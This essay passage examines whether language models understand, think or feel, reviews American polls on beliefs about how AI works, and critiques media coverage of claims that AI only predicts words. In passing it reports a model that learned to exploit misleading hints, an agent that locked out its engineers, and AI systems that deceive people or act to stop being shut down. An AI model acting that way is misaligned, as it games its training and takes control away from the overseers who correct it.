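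Newer models still differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words such as "justice". In the first experiment, each model listed four properties or situations for each of 293 nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social situations, and associations with other words. The researchers then checked whether, for example, the nouns that led people to mention feelings also led the models to mention them. Two groups of people would have an average correlation of about 0.97 with each other, but no model's correlation with people was above 0.38. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and their answers were more like one another's than like people's.

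The human answers in that experiment came from a German study, while the models worked with English translations, which may have lowered the match. But a second experiment with a different list of words had almost the same result, 0.37 for the best models and 0.92 for people. Using another model to sort the answers also made little difference, since two of the researchers got similar scores when they sorted some by hand.

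The gap shrank in a third experiment, in which the researchers directly asked models to rate 751 nouns on 14 features, such as emotion, colour and morality. The best model reached 0.76, not far below the human level of about 0.87, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when answering freely. Models without the later training that turns them into assistants were moderately closer to people, so that training may partly explain the tendency to answer like a dictionary.

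These results support the view that models' concepts differ from ours, especially concepts that involve the body, but they are weaker evidence that models fail to understand. For example, someone who associates "justice" with a courtroom and a feeling of anger doesn't necessarily know more law than someone who associates it with "fairness" and "equality".

### Whether a model "knows" things

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has made a careful case against speaking loosely about what models know. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks a simple chatbot and gets the same answer. It is natural to say that both Bob and the chatbot knew the answer.

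Shanahan points out that Bob, unlike the language model inside the chatbot, is aware that Alice asked the question and that she will believe the answer. He can also check it by looking at a map, asking someone else or going there. The model has only calculated that "Burundi" is a likely continuation. Shanahan thinks that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing a fact about Africa, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is different from knowing a fact about stars. We can say that a model contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

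Shanahan doesn't want to ban words like "thinks" and "believes". People say that a phone "thinks" they are in the car park, which is harmless because nobody takes it literally. Using these words about chatbots is riskier because chatbots' answers are so humanlike that people do take the words literally, and then expect human abilities that the system lacks. He also thinks it is more appropriate to speak of belief when a language model is part of a larger system that can use tools, process images or control a robot.

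By that standard, many systems have changed since Shanahan wrote. An agent that searches for a map, finds that its first answer was wrong and corrects it is doing some of what Bob can do. His argument is still a good reason to ask which system people mean when they say "the AI knows" something.

His claim that the model itself cannot be sensitive to truth is more doubtful. Quattrociocchi goes further in Scientific American, writing that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place". Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which researchers trained a probe, like the ones that found the Othello board, to tell true statements from false ones using the activations inside a small version of Llama 3. On new statements that were clearly true or false, the probe was right 94 percent of the time. The model's activations therefore distinguish true statements from false ones, at least in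 simple cases. The model must have learned this distinction largely from text, so it could go wrong where the text is wrong. The activations may also contain the distinction while the model writes something false.

Some of Quattrociocchi's own evidence comes from an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and explained their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but people referred to facts, past events and experience, while the models' explanations reflected patterns of language. Quattrociocchi infers that the models correlate words instead of making judgments as people do. But both people and models often give inaccurate explanations of how they reached an answer. The comparison is therefore evidence of how they justify their ratings, but it isn't enough to support Quattrociocchi's conclusion about how they arrive at them.

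### Degrees of understanding

Much of this disagreement assumes that a system either understands or doesn't, which Keller and Eisenmann argue is a mistake. If understanding were all or nothing, and the human kind were the only kind, any task on which people succeed and AI fails would prove that AI has no understanding. But people's abilities vary and develop gradually, and we don't conclude that a child has no understanding of other minds just because an adult understands them better.

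Language models have had mixed results on tests of whether they can work out that someone else has a false belief, and it makes little sense to reduce these results to a single yes or no. In one study, a research assistant wrote forty new stories to make sure that they were not in the training text, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In another, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. Other researchers found that GPT-4 could solve a standard puzzle about what one character thinks another believes, but that models sometimes failed when its details changed.

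Whether an AI system understands a subject also depends partly on what we require for understanding. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a framework that separates accounts based on ability from those based on internal models. Under ability-based accounts, a system understands a subject if it performs well enough. Accounts based on internal models also require suitable internal representations of the subject. A chatbot that gave good plumbing advice by matching questions to stored answers might meet the first standard but not the second. Its lack of a suitable internal model would probably become apparent when someone asked about an unusual leak.

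Specifying what a system can do and how far its ability extends to new cases keeps talk of degrees of understanding from becoming too loose. Without those details, one could say that even a phrasebook understands a little. People can check and build on a claim such as "GPT-4 follows simple stories about false beliefs but often fails when the details change." Felt experience may not come in degrees in the same way. Many philosophers think there either is or isn't something it is like to be a given system, however simple the feeling, and evidence of partial functional understanding does not bear on that question.

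### What nobody knows about felt experience

There is no accepted test for whether an AI system feels anything. We assume that other people have feelings because they have bodies and brains like ours and behave as we do. A language model has no such body or brain, and its behavior is much weaker evidence of feeling than a person's. Models learn from billions of sentences in which people describe their feelings, so they could produce convincing descriptions whether or not they felt anything.

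A chatbot's denial that it has feelings is no more informative than a claim that it does. Developers can train a chatbot to deny having feelings, claim them or express uncertainty, and its answer will mostly reflect that choice. Model responses to Xu and colleagues correctly stated that the models had no biological body, but this does not show whether the models feel anything.

Scientific theories of consciousness disagree about whether a chatbot could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, consciousness arises when a system makes information widely available to its many specialised parts, so the right kind of software might be conscious. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of causes and effects in a system, and its supporters argue that an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. Other researchers think that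 feeling depends on being a living body that has to keep itself alive, which would rule out chatbots. Experiments on people and animals have not yet shown which theory is right.

Better grounding would not settle whether an AI is conscious. A robot with cameras and touch sensors has more contact with the world than a text-only model, but global workspace theory is about how a system shares information internally, and integrated information theory is about its physical structure. Adding a camera makes no difference by itself under either theory. Theories that tie consciousness to a living body also require more than sensors, because a factory robot can have sensors without having to find food or repair its own tissues to survive.

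## What the public believes about how AI works

Pollsters have asked Americans about some aspects of how AI works, such as where a chatbot's answers come from and whether AI can think. None of the polls below included a question about whether people accept the deflationary claim as a whole, and the results changed a good deal with small changes in wording.

People mean different things by "AI". For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29 percent, while 8 percent named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator* and 3 percent named search engines. The remaining answers varied widely. Someone who tells a pollster that AI cannot think may therefore have either ChatGPT or a robot in mind.

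### The database picture

The most direct evidence on how people think chatbots work comes from the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, which polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025. Their own analysis was mostly about attitudes to AI, but they released the full data. Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) used the data to look at what people believe a chatbot does when it answers a question:

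| What the chatbot is doing | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

The poll counted "guessing what words should come next" as the correct answer. It is the best of the four options, but it describes pretraining better than it describes a whole deployed system. The poll did not offer an answer such as "working it out step by step", so the 28 percent probably includes both people who think a chatbot is only autocomplete and people who know how it produces text and also think it can reason.

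The database answer is wrong about the model, which contains no table of questions and answers, but it is less wrong about some products. A chatbot with web search may retrieve last night's football score and list its sources, and people who have seen this could reasonably say it looked the answer up. Even then, the model writes the reply itself and can misreport the search results.

When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39 percent of respondents chose reading huge amounts of text, 33 percent thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23 percent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The belief about rules fairly describes some older software. If it were true of chatbots, developers could find the rule behind a bad answer and delete it, but they can't do that with a chatbot's billions of weights.

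Like the parrot slogan, the database picture can't explain the mathematical discoveries of 2026, because a system that only looks up exact answers can't answer a question that nobody has answered before. The database picture makes chatbots seem more reliable than the slogan does, though, since a database sounds like something that somebody has checked, while a parrot might say anything. Punya Mishra thinks the database picture may lead people to trust chatbots too much.

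Few people seem to think a chatbot's answers are always right. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. About 74 percent agreed that an AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 5 percent disagreed. Fewer than 9 percent agreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 adults that ended on April 2, 47 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 45 percent trusted it not much or not at all. People know that databases contain errors, so someone can believe a chatbot looks up its answers in a database and still double-check them.

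Questions about vocabulary make the public look less informed than it is. In the Searchlight poll, only 51 percent knew that an AI "hallucinates" when it makes something up. Another 21 percent thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18 percent that too many questions had overwhelmed it. In the Wisconsin survey, only 40 percent said they knew what people mean by "hallucinating", but about 66 percent agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question. YouGov (2026) found in April that 34 percent of Americans knew what "LLM" (large language model) stands for, but people can understand what a chatbot does without knowing the abbreviation.

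### Whether AI only does what people tell it to do

Eom and colleagues also asked how much people agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music, "can only do what humans tell them to do". 41.5 percent agreed at least somewhat, 33.3 percent disagreed at least somewhat, and the rest did neither.

Some people may agree with that statement because a chatbot normally does nothing until someone types a request, and in that sense it is close to true. But people who give an AI a goal don't choose every step it takes to reach it. When Chen, Benton and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that matched misleading hints, it learned to exploit the hints, although nobody had told it to. Someone who thinks AI can only follow instructions would not expect this, nor would they expect the power-grid agent to lock out its engineers.

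In the same survey, 48.6 percent saw AI as risky for society, counting the top two of five answers. (The summary calls these "very or extremely risky", while the table of results labels them "mostly" and "very".) It is tempting to put the two figures together and conclude that many people see AI as both obedient and dangerous, but the totals don't establish that. If *a* percent of people hold one belief and *b* percent hold another, the share who hold both must be at least

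$$\max(0,\ a+b-100)$$

The two figures, 41.5 and 48.6 percent, add up to 90.1 percent, so it is possible that no respondent held both beliefs. The risk question was also about AI in general. When Eom and colleagues asked about generative AI, the figure was 40.3 percent. Even if some respondents did hold both beliefs, the two are consistent, because a perfectly obedient machine can do a lot of damage if it obeys the wrong person.

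About 65 percent also agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions, which fits poorly with the idea that it is an obedient tool. Combined with the share who agreed that these systems only do what people tell them, this means that nearly 7 percent or more must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may have meant that the company should be held responsible. Others may not have a settled picture of AI and may have judged each statement by how reasonable it sounded.

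### Whether AI can think

Two polls in the summer of 2026 included direct questions about AI's thinking. Between May 29 and June 1, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens whether AI can currently "think and reason better or worse than humans". About seven weeks later, YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens to compare AI's thinking with that of the average person and several other people and groups.

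| Comparison | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and reasoning, compared with humans (May–June) | 17% | 43% |
| Thinking, compared with the average person (July) | 33% | 29% |
| Thinking, compared with the average college professor (July) | 30% | 29% |
| Questions that need factual knowledge (July) | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that need complex reasoning (July) | 33% | 28% |
| Questions that need creativity (July) | 25% | 37% |

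The share who rated AI as better almost doubled between the first two rows. Opinion seldom moves that far in seven weeks, so most of the change probably comes from the wording. Perhaps people take a comparison with "humans" as a question about whether machines are our equals, but treat a comparison with the average person more as a test of knowledge. Another explanation is that "humans" makes people think of the cleverest humans. This seems less likely because in July only slightly more people rated AI as worse than the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson (27 percent) than rated it as better (23 percent).

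Some survey answers may have little to do with AI. In July, 52 percent of respondents said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and 51 percent said it was better than Joe Biden. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put AI ahead of Trump, so the answers presumably depended partly on people's opinions of Trump.

Neither poll offered "AI does not think" as an answer. The 43 percent who chose "worse" in the first poll could include both people who believe AI cannot reason at all and people who believe it reasons slightly less well than a person. But 38 percent credited AI with at least human-level thinking, including 21 percent who said it was about as good as humans. Those people can't consistently hold that AI doesn't reason, which limits how common that belief can be.

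### What people think AI can do

Asking whether AI thinks better than people is also difficult because AI's abilities are uneven. A system that proves new theorems but wrongly subtracts the small kiwis when counting kiwis is better than the average person at some tasks and worse at others. Answers to questions about particular abilities are easier to mark right or wrong.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, asked when AI would be able to do each of sixteen things, with answers ranging from "already can" to "never". Many respondents knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that AI systems can act to stop someone from shutting them down. 24 percent of adults got at least twelve answers right, 61 percent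 got eight to eleven, and 15 percent got seven or fewer.

The score is an imperfect measure of knowledge because it treats AI's inability to experience genuine emotions as a fact, although nobody knows whether AI feels anything. One of the survey's main findings is that 79 percent of high scorers considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. But people earned points for knowing that AI can deceive and resist shutdown, two of the more alarming facts about it, so the gap may reflect awareness of those abilities rather than knowledge of AI in general.

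People who only said they knew a lot gave quite different answers. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46 percent supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, closer than one might expect to the 39 percent of low scorers who did. The Institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and the survey described the arguments on both sides before asking for people's views, so the differences between groups are more informative than the totals.

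Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Americans still rate AI as worse than people at every task the survey asked about in both 2023 and 2026. Between those years, the share who think AI is worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, mostly because more people now think AI does these things about equally well. The public may be underrating AI at medicine. In the trial that Lin described, GPT-4 alone did better than doctors at diagnostic reasoning. But the trial used written cases, and a patient who wants advice may also need someone to examine a rash or notice that they are frightened.

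After seeing an AI succeed at some tasks, people also misjudge which others it will get right. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (*Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing how a model or person had answered one question and predicting how that model or person would do on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to trust them with. People have more reason to be confident in a stronger model, but some of that confidence extends to questions it gets wrong. They can make this error of over-attribution without thinking that the model is conscious or even especially human.

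Using AI doesn't seem to improve people's understanding of it much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, 59 percent of whom said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48 percent right on average, about the same as chance. Among daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49 percent. Regular users in the Searchlight poll were no better than everyone else at identifying what a chatbot does. Among them, 27 percent chose guessing the next words and 44 percent chose the database.

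Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers report, says that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". The comparison can't establish which comes first, since people who feel confident about technology may be more likely to start using AI. But it is evidence against the hope that people will learn how chatbots work just by using them. An ordinary conversation doesn't show whether the answer came from a database or a neural network.

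### Whether AI feels anything

The usual example of over-attribution is believing that a chatbot is conscious. In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and 67 percent chose a rating above the lowest point on the scale. This doesn't show that two-thirds of Americans think ChatGPT is conscious, because a person who is 95 percent sure that it feels nothing might well choose a rating above the lowest point.

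A survey that asked for probabilities gives a clearer picture. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, questioned 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. "Subjective experience" is their term for felt experience, and it covers sights and sounds as well as pleasure and pain. Some of the participants estimated how likely it was that an AI system with such experience would exist by certain dates:

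| Median estimate | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Already exists (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The public's average estimate of the chance that AI would have subjective experience was 16 percent for 2024, much higher than the median of 5 percent, because a minority gave high numbers. The researchers' average was also well above their median. The two groups disagreed more about whether AI would ever have subjective experience. The median member of the public gave a 25 percent chance that it never will, compared with 10 percent for the median researcher.

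Dreksler and colleagues also asked which jobs an AI could do as well as a person without feeling anything. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. No ability on the list got that answer from a majority of the researchers. A belief about feeling can lead to a mistaken belief about ability. Someone who is sure that AI feels nothing, and who thinks a judge has to feel, will conclude that AI could not do a judge's work. They may be right that AI feels nothing, but a system could weigh evidence and apply the law without feeling.

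By 2026, firm denial that AI has feelings was very common. In The Economist/YouGov poll, 83 percent agreed that AI "does not feel joy or pain" and doesn't know from within what love or friendship means, while only 7 percent disagreed. The statement comes from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, though respondents were not told this (YouGov 2026). It combines several claims in attractive language, and people tend to agree with such statements, so the true share who firmly deny that AI has feelings may be lower. Still, most people are not convinced that chatbots have feelings.

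Of the same people, 65 percent said that AI is advancing too quickly. By the formula above, at least 48 percent believed both this and that AI feels nothing. So for roughly half the country, worry about AI does not depend on believing that it has feelings.

People may also credit AI with human qualities indirectly, through the metaphors they use. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected about 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over twelve months. Some compared it to a tool, others to a brain or a thief. In that time, the metaphors became about a third more humanlike by the researchers' measure. A metaphor isn't a considered opinion, and someone who calls AI a "thief" is probably thinking about copyright, not whether AI can feel guilt. But the trend suggests that people can increasingly talk about AI as if it were a person while telling pollsters that it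 has no feelings.

Only some of these beliefs are over-attribution. Thinking that a person writes a chatbot's replies is a mistake. The evidence on whether chatbots have some kind of experience is unsettled, so thinking that one might is not a mistake, but being certain either way would go beyond the evidence.

### Whether educated people are more likely to deny AI's abilities

Some commentators say that educated people are the most likely to flatly deny AI's abilities. Existing surveys do not test this, and the indirect evidence mostly suggests the opposite.

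In the Searchlight poll, college graduates were more likely than others to know that AI learns from huge amounts of text. In the survey by Bryson Gillette, 53 percent of high scorers had been to college, compared with 22 percent of low scorers. Someone who denied that AI has any abilities would have lost a point for each thing it can do, so high scorers are unlikely to have held that view. But these results are averages over large groups, and a small number of highly educated people could reject AI's abilities outright without changing them much.

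Education also made almost no difference to how risky people thought AI was. Eom and colleagues found that 48.3 percent of people with a high school education or less put the risk to society in the top two categories, compared with 48.1 percent of those with a four-year degree. However, 60.7 percent of graduates supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 39.3 percent of the least educated group. This suggests that educated people are not unusually inclined to think AI is worthless.

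There is better data on age and party. According to YouGov, 47 percent of people aged 45 and over said that AI thinks and reasons worse than humans, compared with 38 percent of younger adults. About as many Republicans chose "worse" as chose the other two ratings combined, while Democrats and Independents leaned towards "worse". In the Searchlight poll, older people were also more likely to think that AI follows rules written by programmers. In the July poll, frequent AI users were more likely than people who rarely or never use it to rate AI above humans at all three kinds of question.

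The impression that educated people are the main deniers may come from where the denials are published. Nearly everyone who publishes a magazine essay about AI is highly educated, whether the essay makes the denial or disputes it. A fair test would ask a large sample whether AI can solve a problem nobody has solved before, offer "no, it can only repeat or recombine text" as an answer, and compare people of similar age and experience with AI who differ in education.

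## How the media spread the claim

In June 2025 The Atlantic published an essay by Tyler Austin Harper that extended a fair complaint about marketing into a claim about everything AI will ever do. Apple's paper on puzzles came out within days of the essay. Comparing news coverage of the paper with what the researchers measured shows how a limited result can change when the media report it.

### Harper's essay and Piper's reply

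In the long excerpts in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*, Harper quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI on ChatGPT-4.5's "emotional intelligence" and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on a coming generation of AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". He replies that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, because they write by guessing which word is likely to come next. He also worries about people who call ChatGPT their therapist, and about Mark Zuckerberg's promise that Meta will provide AI friends.

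The worry about friendship depends on whether a chatbot can feel. If a friend has to care about you, a chatbot that feels nothing can't be your friend, however clever it is. Amodei's prediction is about ability, and a system could fulfil it without caring about anybody. Harper answers both the same way, so readers who agree with him about friendship may think they have also learned something about what AI can do.

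Kelsey Piper replied to the essay in The Argument in 2026. Piper had not planned to respond because the essay was old, but says that Harper kept promoting it as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. It is a poor rebuttal to that claim, because Harper writes in it that calling AI a con "isn't to say that the technology is not remarkable", or that it won't transform the world. Slashdot's summary left that passage out, but one reader of the site quoted it.

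### Whether "highbrow misinformation" fits

Piper calls the idea that AI only predicts the next word "highbrow misinformation". The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Highbrow climate misinformation*, uses this term for claims that are rarely strictly false but mislead most readers. They are highbrow partly because the people who believe them are often, in Heath's experience, other professors. They are also highbrow because the text usually includes the accurate version but frames it in a way that leads readers to misunderstand it.

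One of Heath's examples is a headline in which the Guardian blamed 100 "companies" for 71 percent of global emissions. The database behind it covers producers of fossil fuels and cement, including states and state-owned enterprises. Investor-owned corporations accounted for less than half of those emissions, and only two of the ten largest producers were private. Heath has heard activists and academics call for nationalising fossil fuel companies to speed up the move to clean energy, but this makes little sense if governments already own the worst emitters.

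Another example is a study which found that climate change would make world output "decline" by 19 percent by 2050, relative to a future in which the climate stays the same. If the economy would otherwise double, it would still grow to 1.62 times its present size (2 × 0.81). But a newspaper reader who reads that the economy will "contract" would expect people to be poorer than they are now.

In Persuasion's *How to Confront Highbrow Misinformation*, the philosopher Dan Williams describes how writers mislead readers by selecting facts, putting real statistics in a deceptive context and asking for comment from experts who hold the preferred opinion.

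A reader who commented on Piper's article objects that Harper is correct, because language models predict the next token at every stage of training. This is right as a description of how models produce text, and Piper goes too far in calling Harper's statement about guesses false. But Heath's charge can still apply to Harper, because Heath invented the term for statements that are literally correct. Harper also goes beyond describing the mechanism by claiming that models write "not by thinking".

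In other ways the term fits Harper badly. Heath could check the newspapers against a database that lists the producers, but part of the dispute about AI is over what "thinking" means. The statement that models "will not" understand anything is a flat prediction, without the careful wording Heath complains about. Piper partly concedes this by adding that the essay also contains "lowbrow misinformation", meaning ordinary technical errors. The term suits the sentence "it only predicts the next word" better than it suits the whole essay.

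Nobody has measured what readers of the Harper's essay believed afterward, and the few who wrote about it disagreed. In *AI and the man behind the curtain*, the blogger jsr6720 quotes the sentence about guesses and calls such a description "an oversimplification", but says "it does quickly get at the heart of the matter". A person can therefore know that a description leaves things out and still rely on it. On Slashdot, another reader responded to the essay's defenders by citing Anthropic's evidence that models plan rhymes in advance.

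### From Apple's puzzles to the headlines

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) measured how often a handful of models solved four kinds of puzzle as the puzzles got bigger. It calls these puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and concludes that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Its title and abstract are much bolder, and many articles repeated the paper's own phrase "complete accuracy collapse".

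Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, went further in a private message to Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. Mirzadeh said that, judging by what the models write while they work, "their process is not logical and intelligent". Marcus published the message in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM. The researchers therefore contributed to journalists' overstatement of the result.

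The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems* (2025) is a fairly good news report under an alarming headline. It mentions that ordinary models did better than reasoning models on easy puzzles, and that the researchers acknowledged the focus on puzzles as a limitation. It wrongly says that they tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini. They tested o3-mini, a smaller model, and nothing from Google. The paper's introduction names o3 and Gemini as examples of reasoning models, which may explain the mistake. Both outside experts quoted in the article thought the result was bad news for the field. Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating", and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey saw "a potential cul-de-sac".

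Other outlets claimed much more than the data supported. In Futurism's *Apple Researchers Just Released a Damning Paper That Pours Cold Water*, Victor Tangermann wrote that the researchers accused the industry of "grossly overstating" what its best models can do. The paper says only that its results challenge "prevailing assumptions". RCR Wireless' *Work-shy AI collapses under questioning* claimed in its headline that Apple had debunked the "AGI myth". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. An experiment on four puzzles can't establish whether anyone will build it.

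9to5Mac wrote that many models "fundamentally lack a way to represent and execute step-by-step algorithmic logic", although Claude almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi. In another article on the paper, 9to5Mac treated it as an acknowledged fact that ordinary language models "have no ability to reason", although those models also solved the easiest puzzles.

The Guardian also ran a column by Marcus, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. The models, like a patient child, could solve a small Tower of Hanoi, but the headline fits the river puzzle better, because Claude failed a short version of it. Marcus wrote that the paper all but destroys the idea that models can reason "reliably", a narrower claim than many headlines made.

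Some reporting was more careful. In Ars Technica's *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly "reason" through problems*, Benj Edwards (2025) described the models' answers as "consistent with pattern-matching", which allows for other explanations. Information Age's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds* noted that the paper appeared days before Apple made AI announcements.

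### Whether the replies got covered

Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which points out that some of the river puzzles were impossible, is dated June 10. The Guardian's news report came out on June 9, so it could not have included that point. By June 17, Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) reported near the top that Apple's paper had "drawn several rebuttals". Its answer to whether reasoning models can reason was "Sure, up to a point."

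TechSpot's *AI flunks logic test* has one of the harsher headlines, but the article gives a good deal of space to an objection from Sean Goedecke, a software engineer. In the output Goedecke examined, the model immediately ruled out listing over a thousand moves by hand as impossible, then looked for a shortcut. He argues that past eight or nine discs, the puzzle tests whether a model can invent a way to skip the steps rather than whether it can follow them.

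Marcus answered seven of the replies. Willison (2025) linked to Marcus's answer on June 15 in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, but was less impressed by the Apple paper than Marcus was. It seemed to Willison like a more thorough version of the many trick questions that language models get wrong.

The replies did get coverage, but the clearest examples are in specialist publications. This is a common problem in science news because a correction is rarely as exciting as the original story. Reporting Lawsen's reply as a refutation would also have been a mistake. Lawsen wrote that the Apple findings "primarily reflect experimental design limitations", but the Tower of Hanoi result mostly held up when other researchers repeated the test. Lawsen also gave critics of the Apple paper a slogan by asking whether our tests "can distinguish reasoning from typing".

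### Opinion pages, consumer guides and a course

In an opinion piece for the Western Standard, a Canadian news site, IT manager Gleb Lisikh calls language models "supercharged autocomplete engines" with "No rules, no logic". Lisikh argues that their architecture makes deduction impossible and that they will always be "linguistic pattern engines". The computer-checked proofs of 2026 contradict the claim about deduction. Lisikh lists systems that pursue a goal and improve through feedback and trial and error among the more promising alternatives, but developers already train language models that way.

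TechRadar's *5 common myths about AI tools, debunked* starts by rightly rejecting the myth that AI thinks like a human, and it gives sensible warnings about bias and vague instructions. But it also describes the most advanced models as "essentially complex autocomplete aides" and says that AI models can only do what people have trained or told them to do. Two in five people in the Wisconsin survey agreed with a similar claim, though they didn't necessarily get it from guides like this one.

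The same shift happens within a single lesson of "The Bullshit Machines", an online course about chatbots. In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, Bergstrom and West ask students to finish a sentence about a horse and a cow returning home to the ____. Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT. The lesson then says that language models are "fundamentally" autocomplete systems like the one on a phone.

Later in the lesson, Bergstrom and West write that chatbots could not hold a conversation so well if they were "merely text prediction systems", and they describe training on human feedback. They also write that models "don't reason the way that people do", which is largely true. But the box that sums up the lesson has a stronger warning against thinking that models "are capable of logical reasoning". The lesson fits Heath's description better than Harper's essay does, because it includes the accurate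 version but omits it from the part that students are most likely to remember. The chats shown in the lesson date from January 2025, when the stronger claim was easier to defend.

*A.I. Isn't People*, from the newsletter Today in Tabs, makes a different mistake. It quotes the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus saying that nobody really understands how language models work, and calls this false because the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a working one in 200 lines of code. That code shows how to train and run a network, but not what a trained network has learned, which researchers have only partly worked out.

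Plenty of critical journalism avoids these errors. In an essay for The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell credits AI with "excellent abilities" and then quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, reposted a column by Christopher Mims with the headline "We Now Know How AI 'Thinks'—and It's Barely Thinking at All". The headline is sweeping, but the column describes research suggesting that models rely on long lists of rules of thumb, which would help explain why they struggle with unfamiliar tasks. Researchers can test that explanation, whereas very few predictions follow from calling a model a parrot.

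### Why the claim spreads

Lin thinks slogans become misleading when people take them out of the argument they came from. There is good evidence that this happens. Examples include "stochastic parrot" and Slashdot's summary of Harper, which left out his main concession. But we can't tell from such examples how much of the public's picture of AI comes from slogans.

Piper adds that the autocomplete slogan is catchier and more reassuring than an accurate description, and that anyone who repeats it can quote "a wide range of credentialed and respected people". For example, they could quote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, in which Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues call it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. The paper compares the models to print and internet search, which also let people use information that others have gathered. This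 is a serious position, but a journalist in a hurry could easily shorten it to "AI just copies things".

It is less clear that journalists' reliance on experts favours the deflationary side. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) describes earlier research on 30 years of British and American reporting, which found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space. The same research found that reporters preferred industry experts to university ones, and people who sell AI have little reason to say that it merely repeats text.

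Distrust of company marketing is the best documented motive, because the writers state it themselves. Harper cites a Pew study in which 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, thought AI would make the United States better, and he calls the public's suspicion "something to build on". Suspicion is reasonable when a company describes its own product, but a product can do a great deal even if the company exaggerates. Assuming the opposite of the advertisement therefore isn't a good way to learn what the product can do.

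Piper suggests that journalists judge AI by its prose. They are unusually good at writing, and AI is not yet as good as the best of them, so they see it at its least impressive. Programmers, analysts and economists have seen it do things they knew to be hard. This is plausible, but Piper's evidence is personal experience, and the reader who defended Harper thinks writers are the people most likely to be awed by a machine that writes. A survey comparing journalists' opinions of AI with the work they use it for could help settle the matter. For now, Piper's explanation is a guess, as is the idea that the slogan spreads because it is reassuring.

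### Content analyses of AI news

The tone of news about AI became more alarmed in the year around ChatGPT's release. We might have expected calm coverage if the press had mainly told people that AI is glorified autocomplete. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after November 30, 2022. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk, and by the part AI played in it.

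| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related sentences with AI as the source of danger, first coder | 35% | 64% |
| The same, second coder | 31% | 67.5% |
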